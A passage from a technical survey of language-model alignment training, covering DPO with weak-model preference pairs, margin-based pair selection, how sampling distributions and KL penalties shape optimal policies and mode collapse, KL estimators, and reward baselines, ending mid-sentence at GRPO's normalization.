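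The pattern was similar for response quality, though the effects were smaller. Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model close to or better than Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the remaining preferred responses lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. Training the 8B model to prefer its own responses to the 3B model's raised the average to 64.3, while reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2. The gains are small, so the contrasts with fine-tuning and with the reversed labels are more convincing than the gains themselves.

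Geng and colleagues' largest experiment started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, which averaged 57.2 over eleven benchmarks. Training on the official Tülu 3 preference data, which uses responses from much larger models and about $10,000 of judging by GPT-4o, raised the average to 63.0. The researchers instead paired answers from Qwen 2.5 3B with answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B and always labeled the 3B model's answer as preferred, without judging either. Training on these pairs raised the average to 63.4.

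Qwen 2.5 3B is "weak" only on some measures. It averages 57.5, about the same as the model it helped to train, and scores 63.1 on the MATH benchmark against that model's 31.2. The MATH gain is therefore no evidence of learning from weaker answers. Better evidence comes from IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, where the preferred model scored 64.0, the starting model 71.3 and the trained model 78.6. Training on pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B Qwen models, with the 1.5B model's answers preferred, also raised the average to 59.3, even though the 1.5B model itself averages only 45.8.

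Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the result for logistic regression. The student moves along the difference between two teachers, so errors the teachers share cancel out. In high dimensions, the remaining errors are nearly unrelated to the student's own, and the student improves if training stops early enough.

Absolute quality still matters. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved as the quality gap grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale and then levelled off, but the 1.5B model's answers helped less than expected from the quality gap. Training the student to prefer the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model left it worse than before training. Both responses lost probability in these runs. Geng and colleagues suggest that when both answers are far better than the student's own, lowering their probability removes good behaviour.

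*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the preferred responses limits what DPO can achieve and that the quality of the rejected ones matters much less. In both this account and that of Geng and colleagues, making the rejected response even worse adds little once it is clearly worse than the preferred one. They disagree about whether better preferred responses keep helping. Geng and colleagues found that the benefit mostly stops when those responses reach the student's own level, but their student had already been fine-tuned on strong responses, which may have already provided part of that benefit.

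### Choosing pairs by margin

Many developers keep only pairs whose responses clearly differ. They measure the difference in at least three ways: by the responses' ratings, by the probabilities the reference model assigns to them, and by the similarity of their hidden states. A pair can be close on one measure and far apart on another.

Ratings are the easiest way to measure the gap between two responses, since most datasets include them. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that about half of the pairs in UltraFeedback differ by less than one point. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three rating-gap groups and found that results got worse as the gap shrank. The close pairs did help when only their preferred responses were used for supervised fine-tuning. Their method, MixDPO, therefore trains with DPO on the clear pairs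 first and then fine-tunes on the close ones. They explain the benefit in terms of displacement, but label errors could also explain it. Swapping the labels on two almost equally good answers does little harm to fine-tuning but reverses the direction of a DPO update.

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) scores many samples per prompt with a reward model. Pairing a response that scored two standard deviations above the mean with one that scored two below usually worked better than pairing the best with the worst. Pairs with very close scores again did poorly.

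Researchers can also use the reference model to select training pairs. In *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025) keep a pair if the reference's average log-probability per token differs enough between the two responses, in either direction. Such pairs tend to have larger rating gaps, even when the reference assigns the higher average to the rejected response. One Llama model scored 7.80 out of 10 on MT-Bench after training on a selected 31% of UltraFeedback, compared with 7.40 after training on the full dataset. Mistral-7B gained 0.17 with 70% of the data and almost nothing with 48%. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so the smaller gains could be noise.

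### When the best answer depends on what it meets

Filtering changes which responses meet each other, and so does the choice of model that writes them. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, work out what this does to the optimum. They mostly study Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that uses the probability of winning a comparison directly as the reward. If $\mu$ is the sampling distribution from which both responses in each pair come, the objective is

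$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[P(y \succ y')\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

This has the same form as the RLHF objective, so its solution does too:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{w_\mu(y)/\beta}, \qquad w_\mu(y) = \sum_{y'} \mu(y')\, P(y \succ y').$$

Here $w_\mu(y)$ is the average win rate of $y$ against the sampled responses. Sometimes $y$ is compared with a copy of itself, which counts as a win rate of 0.5.

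Suppose that, of three responses, A beats B and C 60% of the time each, and B beats C 90% of the time. A beats each of the others more often than not, so it is arguably the best. The table lists the average win rates under two sampling distributions, along with the optimal probabilities for a uniform reference and a beta of 0.1.

| Response | Win rate, uniform sampling | Optimal probability | Win rate, weights 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | Optimal probability |
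|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.567 | 40% | 0.555 | 62% |
| B | 0.600 | 56% | 0.495 | 34% |
| C | 0.333 | 4% | 0.275 | 4% |

B ranks above A under uniform sampling because it beats the weak response C so heavily. When C makes up less than a quarter of the samples, A ranks above B, even though the preferences, the reference model and beta are unchanged.

Chen, He and colleagues prove that when one response beats all others, no fixed sampling distribution always puts it first. For any particular set of preferences with such a response, some distribution does, and giving more weight to better responses tends to work. Keeping the whole ranking in order is harder, because for some sets of preferences no distribution that includes every response can do so.

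When preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, this dependence disappears entirely for DPO and partly for IPO. The model implies that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. The example breaks this rule, since A beats C only 60% of the time. When the rule holds, IPO ranks the responses correctly under any sampling, but the gaps between them still vary. If three responses follow Bradley-Terry with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, beta is 0.1 and the reference is uniform, IPO makes the first response 7.7 times as likely as the second under uniform sampling and 9.3 times as likely under the skewed weights.

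DPO has the same optimum for every sampling distribution that includes all the responses if and only if the preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly. Otherwise, DPO finds the implicit rewards that reproduce each response's average win rate against the sampled responses. A higher implicit reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so DPO ranks responses by the same average as IPO, and in the example its choice also switches from B to A. Even unlimited data would not remove this dependence on the sampling distribution. Human preferences are unlikely to fit Bradley-Terry exactly because they mix several criteria and several people, but how far they depart from it in practice has to be measured.

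### Feeding the policy back into its own training

The change in the gaps is one case of a more general result. When the preferences meet a condition that often holds among the leading responses, sampling good responses more often makes IPO's optimal policy favour the top ones more strongly. A policy that favours good responses also samples them more often, so repeated rounds of training can reinforce the effect.

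Chen, He and colleagues model the repeated rounds with two settings. A share $\lambda$ of the sampled responses comes from the current policy $\pi_t$, and the rest from a fixed source. The reference is a mixture of the current policy and a fixed model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, with weight $\alpha$ on the current policy, much as in training methods that update the reference:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\, e^{w_t(y)/\beta}.$$

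Here $w_t$ is the average win rate against the current mixture of samples.

The policy can oscillate if preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A policy that leans towards rock fills the next round's comparisons with rock, so paper wins that round, and scissors the one after. If each response beats the next with probability $\tfrac12 + a$, and the fixed source and fixed model are uniform, the balanced policy is unstable when

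$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1.$$

When $a = 0.3$ and all samples come from the current policy, a beta of 0.5 makes the policy oscillate if $\alpha$ is above about 0.94. With beta at 0.1, it oscillates even if the reference never moves. For DPO, the second term is 16 times as large, so the same instability appears at a beta four times as high.

They also give a condition that guarantees convergence to a single policy from any starting point, for any preferences:

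$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\big\lVert P - \tfrac12 \big\rVert_2 < 1.$$

The norm is the largest factor by which the matrix of win probabilities, with 0.5 subtracted from every entry, can stretch a vector. In the rock-paper-scissors case with $\beta = 0.5$, the condition requires $\alpha$ to be below 0.48. This is conservative, since the balanced policy stays locally stable for $\alpha$ up to 0.94. The condition is easier to satisfy with a larger $\beta$, more samples from the fixed source, or a reference that stays closer to the fixed model.

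When preferences have a clear and consistent order, the danger is collapse. If the reference is always the latest policy ($\alpha = 1$), the probability of the top response tends to one. If $\alpha$ is below 1, we can find the end point by setting $\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t$ in the update, which gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{w(y)/(\beta(1-\alpha))}.$$

A reference that is 90% current policy therefore ends up acting like a fixed reference with a $\beta$ ten times smaller. At this end point, the fixed model's probabilities still keep their full weight, and they make little difference only when $\beta(1-\alpha)$ is so small that the win rates outweigh them. Chen, He and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a more diverse fixed model cannot prevent concentration, because its influence fades over the rounds.

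To test the theory, they used HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four responses per prompt, picked one of the five criteria at random for each pair, and turned the difference in ratings into a win probability. This gave 4,924 sets of preferences with a strongly consistent order and 118 with cycles. They ran the update formula for 3,000 rounds on each set. On average, oscillations grew and entropy fell as $\alpha$ increased or $\beta$ decreased, as the theory predicts.

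These simulations used four possible responses and no language model. Choosing the criterion at random also produces cycles that a single group of raters might not show. Even so, only about 2% of the retained sets were cyclic, so collapse looks like the more common risk.

The evidence that sampling from the current policy drives that collapse is weaker. The main experiments kept $\lambda$ at 0.5 and changed only beta and $\alpha$. When Chen, He and colleagues varied $\lambda$ separately, a larger share of samples from the current policy slightly raised the final entropy for preferences with a consistent order. In these simulations, the collapse came mostly from a moving reference and a small beta.

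## What does a KL penalty keep from the reference model in reinforcement learning?

At the optimum, a KL penalty preserves the reference model's odds between any two responses with the same reward. It preserves much less variety when rewards differ, because a small penalty coefficient (beta) shifts the odds heavily toward a response with even a slightly higher reward. Outputs can therefore collapse onto a few responses even when the reference stays fixed.

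### The odds between two responses

In the formula for the optimal policy, dividing one response's probability by another's cancels $Z(x)$, and taking logarithms gives

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}.$$

If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the odds equal the reference's odds for any beta. If they differ, a smaller beta magnifies the effect on the odds. A reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 when beta is 0.1, by about 22,000 when beta is 0.01, and by about $10^{43}$ when beta is 0.001.

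Suppose a mathematics problem has two correct answers, with reference probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01, and a wrong answer with a probability of 0.90. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and the wrong one gets 0. With beta at 0.1, the optimal probabilities are about 0.90, 0.10 and 0.0004. The policy is almost always right, but it still gives the first correct answer nine times as often as the second, and lowering beta further would not change that ratio.

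GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue from this identity in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that mode collapse is often the correct solution to the problem developers have set. They want every high-reward response to have a high probability, but the optimum doesn't provide this when beta is small and rewards vary, or when rewards are equal but the reference model strongly favours some of the good responses. They describe 0.001 as a commonly used beta.

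*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same optimum. It argues that a KL penalty prevents collapse because every response the reference gives a nonzero probability keeps one. The probability does stay nonzero, but a response with a probability of $10^{-43}$ will never appear in practice.

When the rarer of two responses has the higher reward, the identity gives the beta at which they become equally likely. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a common response had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference, while a rarer one had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two should become equally likely at a beta of $0.25 / 1.90$, or about 0.13. As predicted, the trained policy favoured the common response at a beta of 0.15 and the rarer one at 0.10.

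### Why training can lose correct answers

In the example with equal rewards, the rare correct answer became ten times as likely as it was under the reference. A sample of ten responses would include it about 65% of the time, up from 10%. With rewards of 0 and 1, the optimal policy raises the probability of every correct response by the same factor.

Real models sometimes do worse than the exact optimum. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check of correctness as the reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) cites several studies in which RLVR made single answers more accurate but reduced the chance of finding at least one correct answer in many attempts, sometimes to below the base model's level. The exact optimum makes a correct answer more likely on every problem that the reference sometimes solves, so training that leaves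 a model below that level cannot have reached the optimum.

Dymetman explains that without a penalty, every policy that is always correct gets the maximum reward, whether it gives one correct answer or all of them. A KL penalty breaks this tie. As beta approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, the reference with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. In the example, the filtered model gives the two correct answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

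But the objective favours the filtered model only slightly. Its KL divergence from the reference is $-\log 0.10$, or 2.30, while a policy that always gives the common correct answer has a divergence of $-\log 0.09$, or 2.41. With beta at 0.1, their penalties differ by about 0.01 of reward. A policy would therefore score higher on the objective by abandoning the rare correct answer if that raised its accuracy by just over one percentage point. With beta at 0.001, an increase of about a hundredth of a percentage point would be enough.

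A network may face this trade-off if it cannot represent the filtered model exactly. Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. The reference produces valid sequences 35% of the time. The trained policy chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it cannot check the last token against the first, but it can still produce valid sequences by repeating one token. With beta at 0.2, the three sequences that repeat one token had 97% of the probability between them, and when beta was 0.1, a single sequence had 97%, although nine are valid.

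A large language model is far more flexible than this, and Dymetman presents the mechanism as a qualitative prediction. Limited capacity is also only one cause of the collapse. A version of the policy that could represent the filtered model still collapsed at small betas when training started from the reference, but it collapsed much less when training started from a policy already trained with a moderate beta.

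Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, place the cause in the pursuit of expected reward itself. They analyse a policy with one adjustable score for each outcome, trained by exact gradient ascent without a penalty. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $A_i$ is its advantage, with the policy's current average reward as the baseline, then

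$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i A_i - p_j A_j.$$

Two correct answers have the same advantage, but the more common one gets a larger update because its probability multiplies that advantage. In the example, the odds of the common answer over the rare one rise under this equation from 9 to 1 to about 70 to 1 by the time 90% of responses are correct, and to about 240 to 1 at 99%. The rare answer's probability is then 0.4%, compared with 1% under the reference. Unlike the optimum, this mechanism can make a correct answer less likely than it was before training.

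Sinha and colleagues state that the equation holds with or without a KL penalty, but their derivation leaves the penalty out. Adding the penalty replaces the reward in the equation with $r - \beta \log(p/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. At the regularized optimum this quantity is the same for every outcome, so all the advantages are zero and the odds settle at 9 to 1. With a small $\beta$ the pull towards that point is weak, and a training run may end long before reaching it. The drift depends on the update rule as well as the objective. A rule that raised the log-probabilities of all correct answers by the same amount would leave their odds unchanged.

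An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues supports this account of training better than it supports their own account of the optimum. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with equal reward for both. Across several betas and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up outputting a single number. Most, but not all, settled on 1, which was the more likely answer before training. At the optimum, the two numbers would have kept their original odds, so 2 could not have overtaken 1.

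### Raising the reward for rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the optimum by changing the rewards. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), has four steps for each batch of responses:

1. Set a reward threshold, and treat every response at or above it as good.
2. Find the good response with the highest reference probability. This response, $z$, is the anchor.
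3. Replace the reward of each good response $y$ with $r(z) + \beta\,[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)]$.
4. Leave the other rewards unchanged and carry out the usual update.

In the example, the anchor is the common correct answer, which keeps its reward of 1. The rare correct answer's reward rises to $1 + 0.1 \log 9$, or about 1.22. This increase exactly offsets the reference model's preference for the common answer, so the optimal policy makes the two answers equally likely.

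In the experiment with 1 and 2, many MARA runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the required format. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts. They scored its answers with a reward model and treated an upper percentile of each batch as good. The table compares MARA with RLOO, the algorithm they built it on. The held-out reward comes from a second reward model, and the last column shows the number of functionally distinct answers to each test prompt.

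| Method | Training reward | Held-out reward | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA did not restore the semantic diversity lost in training. The standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25, so the gain with reverse KL could be noise. The gain with forward KL is about two standard errors. In two drug-design tasks, MARA found about 4% more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method at the lower score threshold and 11–12% more at the higher one.

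MARA's optimum is the same as if the reference gave every good response the same probability as the anchor. This removes an unwanted preference for common answers, but also some protection against a faulty reward. If the reward model gives a strange response too high a reward, MARA raises that reward further because the reference rarely produces the response.

Sinha and colleagues correct the reward without using the reference model. They divide each reward by the frequency of its outcome among the responses sampled for the same prompt, with a minimum value for the divisor. If nine of ten responses give one correct answer and the tenth gives another, each with a reward of 1, the rewards become about 1.1 and 10, ignoring that minimum. In theory, each outcome's probability then converges to a value proportional to its original reward.

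They tested this on HypoSpace, a benchmark of reasoning problems with known sets of valid answers. Ordinary GRPO, with a KL penalty towards the pretrained model, recovered 16% of the valid causal graphs, 32% of the valid 3D structures and 10% of the valid Boolean programs. With the correction, it recovered 44%, 90% and 61%. The corrected result on the causal task ranged from 18% to 44% depending on group size and the limit on the divisor, but all fifteen combinations of these settings beat ordinary GRPO.

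These gains are much larger than MARA's on chat, but the method depends on outcomes that repeat. If ten sampled essays are all different, each has a frequency of 0.1, so the correction multiplies all their rewards by the same amount.

### Forward and reverse KL

The usual penalty is reverse KL, and forward KL swaps the two distributions. Many researchers expect reverse KL to concentrate on one peak of a target distribution and forward KL to cover every peak. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this intuition applies when the model is too simple to match the target, as when fitting a single bell curve to two peaks. A flexible model can match the target by minimizing either divergence.

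The direction of the penalty also changes the target. With a forward KL penalty, and as long as the reference can produce a response with the highest reward, the optimum is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\Lambda - r(x,y)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Equal rewards again leave the reference's odds unchanged. Unequal rewards have a gentler effect. If the reference makes two responses equally likely, their rewards are 1 and 0.9, and beta is 0.01, the optimal odds are about 20 to 1 with forward KL and 22,000 to 1 with reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the strength of the penalty matters more than its direction, but at a fixed beta the direction can make a large difference.

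The table applies the different objectives to the example with two correct answers. Beta is 0.1 wherever there is a penalty.

| Policy | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| Optimum with reverse KL | 90% | 10% | 0.04% |
| Optimum with forward KL | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| Filtered model | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Optimum with MARA and reverse KL | 50% | 50% | 0.02% |
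| Inverse probability scaling, no penalty | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The forward KL penalty leaves far more probability on the wrong answer because it increases when the policy gives very little probability to any answer the reference model often produces, whether or not that answer is right.

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) nevertheless use divergences of this kind to preserve diversity. They argue that reverse KL narrows the policy, while training without any penalty does nothing to stop it from drifting away from what it knew. Their method, DPH-RL, uses either forward KL or the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, estimated on responses from the initial policy. They compare this to rehearsal, since training keeps returning to solutions that the current policy may have stopped producing. On mathematics and database queries, they report better results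 for both single and repeated attempts, with less forgetting on other tasks. The optimum in the table cannot explain the better accuracy, so the benefit probably comes from how the policy changes during training.

Dymetman also favours forward KL, but measured from the filtered model instead of the whole reference. That objective rewards coverage of correct answers only. It requires samples from the filtered model, or a good approximation, which are hard to get when the reference is rarely right. A limited model can also lose most of its accuracy under this objective. In Dymetman's three-token problem, the best policy by this measure produced valid outputs only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the reference and nearly 100% for the collapsed policies.

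These groups agree that an ordinary KL penalty does not reliably prevent collapse, but they disagree about what should replace it. GX-Chen and colleagues, like Sinha and colleagues, would make equally good answers equally likely, whereas Dymetman treats the filtered model, with its 9 to 1 odds, as the natural target. The better choice depends on why the reference prefers one answer. If the rare proof is harder to follow and the automatic check ignores clarity, the 9 to 1 preference contains useful information. If the preference reflects only how often a method appeared in the training data, equal odds may be better.

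### Responses that the reference almost never gives

When the reference model rarely produces a response, that response has a lower probability in the optimal policy and is less likely to be sampled in training. Suppose a response has a reward of 1 and nearly everything else has a reward of 0. With beta at 0.1, the optimal policy gives that response at least half its probability only if the reference produces it more than about once in 22,000 samples. With beta at 0.001, the threshold falls to about $10^{-434}$, so the penalty hardly affects the optimum. But training can reinforce a response only after the policy samples it, and a response with a probability of one in a billion may never appear.

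The usual KL penalty rules out any response that has zero probability under the reference model, but GX-Chen and colleagues show that a forward KL penalty can allow such a response if its reward is higher than that of anything the reference model produces.

*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) had already found a more severe version of this problem in reference policies that predict a mean action and a variance around it. For Gaussian distributions, the KL penalty contains the term $(m - m_{\mathrm{ref}})^2 / (2 s_{\mathrm{ref}}^2)$, where $m$ and $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the two means and $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference's standard deviation. If the means differ by 1, this term is 0.5 when $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is 1 and 5,000 when it is 0.01.

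The experimenters fixed the reference's mean at a level that achieved 60% of the best possible performance and changed only its variance. As the variance approached zero, the penalty and gradients exploded, training became unstable, and performance stalled or fell. An overconfident reference can therefore do harm even when its typical action is reasonable. For language models, the penalty grows more slowly, with the logarithm of the probability, so a token with a reference probability of one in a million adds at most about 14 times beta.

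### How the KL estimator changes the penalty

Algorithms can only estimate the KL divergence from sampled tokens, and the choice of estimator affects the penalty. Let $\rho = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ be the ratio of the two models' probabilities for a sampled token. Two common estimators are

$$K_1 = -\log \rho, \qquad K_3 = \rho - 1 - \log \rho.$$

When the samples come from the current policy, $K_1$ and $K_3$ both have the correct average. In the earlier example, the policy gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference gives each 0.5. $K_1$ is then 0.59 for the first response and −1.61 for the second, while $K_3$ is 0.14 for the first and 2.39 for the second. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, both average 0.37, the true divergence.

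However, training uses the gradient, and a correct average does not guarantee a correct gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared the two estimators both when the estimate is subtracted from the reward as if it were a fixed number and when it is added to the loss and differentiated directly.

| Estimator and position | Average effect of the gradient | Training on mathematics |
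|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ in the reward | Reverse KL penalty, as intended | Stable |
| $K_1$ in the loss | None | Often unstable |
| $K_3$ in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| $K_3$ in the loss | Forward KL penalty on each token | Stable |

The two-response example shows why $K_3$ fails in the reward. The policy produces the second response less often than the reference does, so the penalty should encourage it. Subtracting $K_1$, which is −1.61 here, does so by raising the reward for that response by 1.61. Subtracting $K_3$ instead lowers the reward by 2.39, which pushes the policy even further from the reference.

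With $K_1$ in the loss, the gradient for each sampled token is $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$. This averages to zero because the probabilities always sum to one, so the term adds noise without adding a penalty. With $K_3$ in the loss, the gradient is $-\rho \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, and its average is

$$-\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) = -\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y),$$

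which is the gradient of the forward KL. GRPO normally uses this version, so developers who believe they are applying a reverse KL penalty may be applying something closer to a forward one.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with KL penalty weights (beta) from 0.05 to 1. Of the two stable versions of the penalty, $K_1$ in the reward did better. With beta at 0.05, it outperformed the other by a relative average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology for Qwen, and by 16% and 4% for Llama.

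They attribute the difference to the correct gradient, but the penalty's strength could also explain some of it. Lower betas gave better results with both versions, and the same beta restrains the model by different amounts under the forward and reverse penalties. In the table of objectives above, the forward penalty left 9% of the probability on the wrong answer, compared with 0.04% for the reverse penalty. A fairer test would tune beta separately for each estimator, including values below 0.05.

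The estimates become less reliable when the samples come from an older policy, as they do when developers generate responses and update the model in parallel. None of the four versions then has the correct gradient. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat the direction, normalization and estimator as separate choices and ask how to weight the samples for each combination. An inexact penalty can still help. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on arithmetic puzzles with heavily delayed samples and beta at 0.005, both stable versions prevented the instability seen without a penalty.

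### Do current recipes keep the penalty?

Early RLHF kept the KL penalty and adjusted its weight, beta, during training. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first RLHF work on language models set a target KL and raised beta by at most 2% per update when the policy exceeded that target. As a result, runs with different random seeds ended with about the same divergence.

A target of this kind is easier to interpret than a fixed beta. With rewards of 0 and 1, and a share $a$ of the reference's answers correct, Dymetman shows that reaching an accuracy of $\mu$ at the optimum requires

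$$\beta = \left[\log \frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + \log \frac{1-a}{a}\right]^{-1}.$$

Reaching 90% accuracy requires a beta of about 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and about 0.46 if it is right half the time. The same beta therefore has different effects on different models, and even on easy and hard problems in the same training run.

Published recipes for reasoning models now differ on whether to use a KL penalty. Dymetman notes that GRPO, the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1, includes one, but that DAPO, an open reinforcement learning system from 2025, and some other work dropped it as too conservative for long chains of reasoning. *SAGE* (2026) lists further alternatives, including forward KL and schedules that weaken the penalty during training. Another option is to keep the penalty but periodically reset the reference model. Shah and colleagues cite earlier work in which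 such resets closed the performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

*SAGE* reports that weakening or removing the penalty can improve the chance of success over many attempts, but often makes training unstable, encourages exploitation of the reward, or lowers single-attempt accuracy. The improvement over many attempts does not necessarily mean that answers are more varied. Because only one attempt has to be correct, the success rate can rise when the policy solves more problems, even if it solves each in fewer ways.

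Training with a very small beta may also differ little from training without the penalty. In the example with two correct answers and beta at 0.001, moving from the reference to the filtered model raises accuracy from 10% to 100% and incurs a penalty of only 0.0023 in reward. Among models that always answer correctly, the penalty is lowest for the one that keeps the reference's odds between the two correct answers, but always giving the more common answer adds only about 0.0001 to it.

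## Does the reward baseline change what is learned, or only reduce noise?

Reinforcement learning usually subtracts a baseline from each response's reward to get the advantage. Textbooks present the baseline as a way to reduce noise, because under two conditions it doesn't change the average update. Current training recipes often don't meet those conditions, so the baseline can affect which answers the model learns to give.

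### Why a baseline cancels on average

For a single prompt, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

REINFORCE, the classic policy gradient algorithm, estimates the right-hand side from sampled responses. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward removes the term $\mathbb{E}[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$. If $b$ does not depend on $y$, this term is

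$$b \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The proof requires that the response come from the current policy and that the baseline be independent of that response given the prompt. Han and Hu (2026) point out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that the baseline may still be random and may depend on other responses to the same prompt.

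Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one adjustable score controls the odds of a correct answer, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.1 for a correct answer and −0.9 for a wrong one. Multiplying by the advantage gives these updates to the score:

| Baseline | Update after a correct answer | Update after a wrong answer | Average update |
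|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The choice of baseline changes the noise in the gradient but not its average, and the mean reward of 0.9 produces the most noise of the three baselines. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for the lowest-variance baseline, which weights each reward by the squared size of its gradient. This baseline equals the mean reward only if successes and failures move the model by about the same amount. In the example they don't, and the lowest-variance baseline is 0.1. Longer responses tend to have larger gradients, and length often correlates with reward, so Han and Hu warn that the mean may be far from optimal for language models too.

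### Baselines from a group of responses

Most recent algorithms sample a group of $G$ responses to each prompt and use the group's own rewards as the baseline. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) gives each response the mean reward of the others:

$$b_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \ne i} r_j.$$

This baseline satisfies the independence condition. The group mean $\bar r$ does not, since it includes the response's own reward, but the violation is harmless because

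$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i).$$

With eight responses, the group mean makes every update seven-eighths as large, which a slightly higher learning rate would offset.

The group mean also turns reinforcement learning into a set of pairwise comparisons. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) derive the update from pairs of responses, using the identity

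$$\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i) = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i<j} (r_i - r_j)\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_j)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the same as in DPO's gradient, but here the reward gap determines each pair's weight, while in DPO the policy and reference margins determine it.

Other kinds of dependence can be harmful. A baseline that perfectly predicted each response's own reward would make every advantage zero, and the model would learn nothing. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, had to avoid this because their probe predicts the baseline from the model's hidden states during a response. They sample two responses per prompt and predict each one's baseline from the other's hidden states. Using only two responses per prompt also lets a batch with a fixed number of responses cover more prompts, which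 lowers the variance of the gradient. Their method outperformed DAPO, which used eight responses per prompt, on training data from six domains.

### What GRPO's division changes

GRPO subtracts the group mean and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

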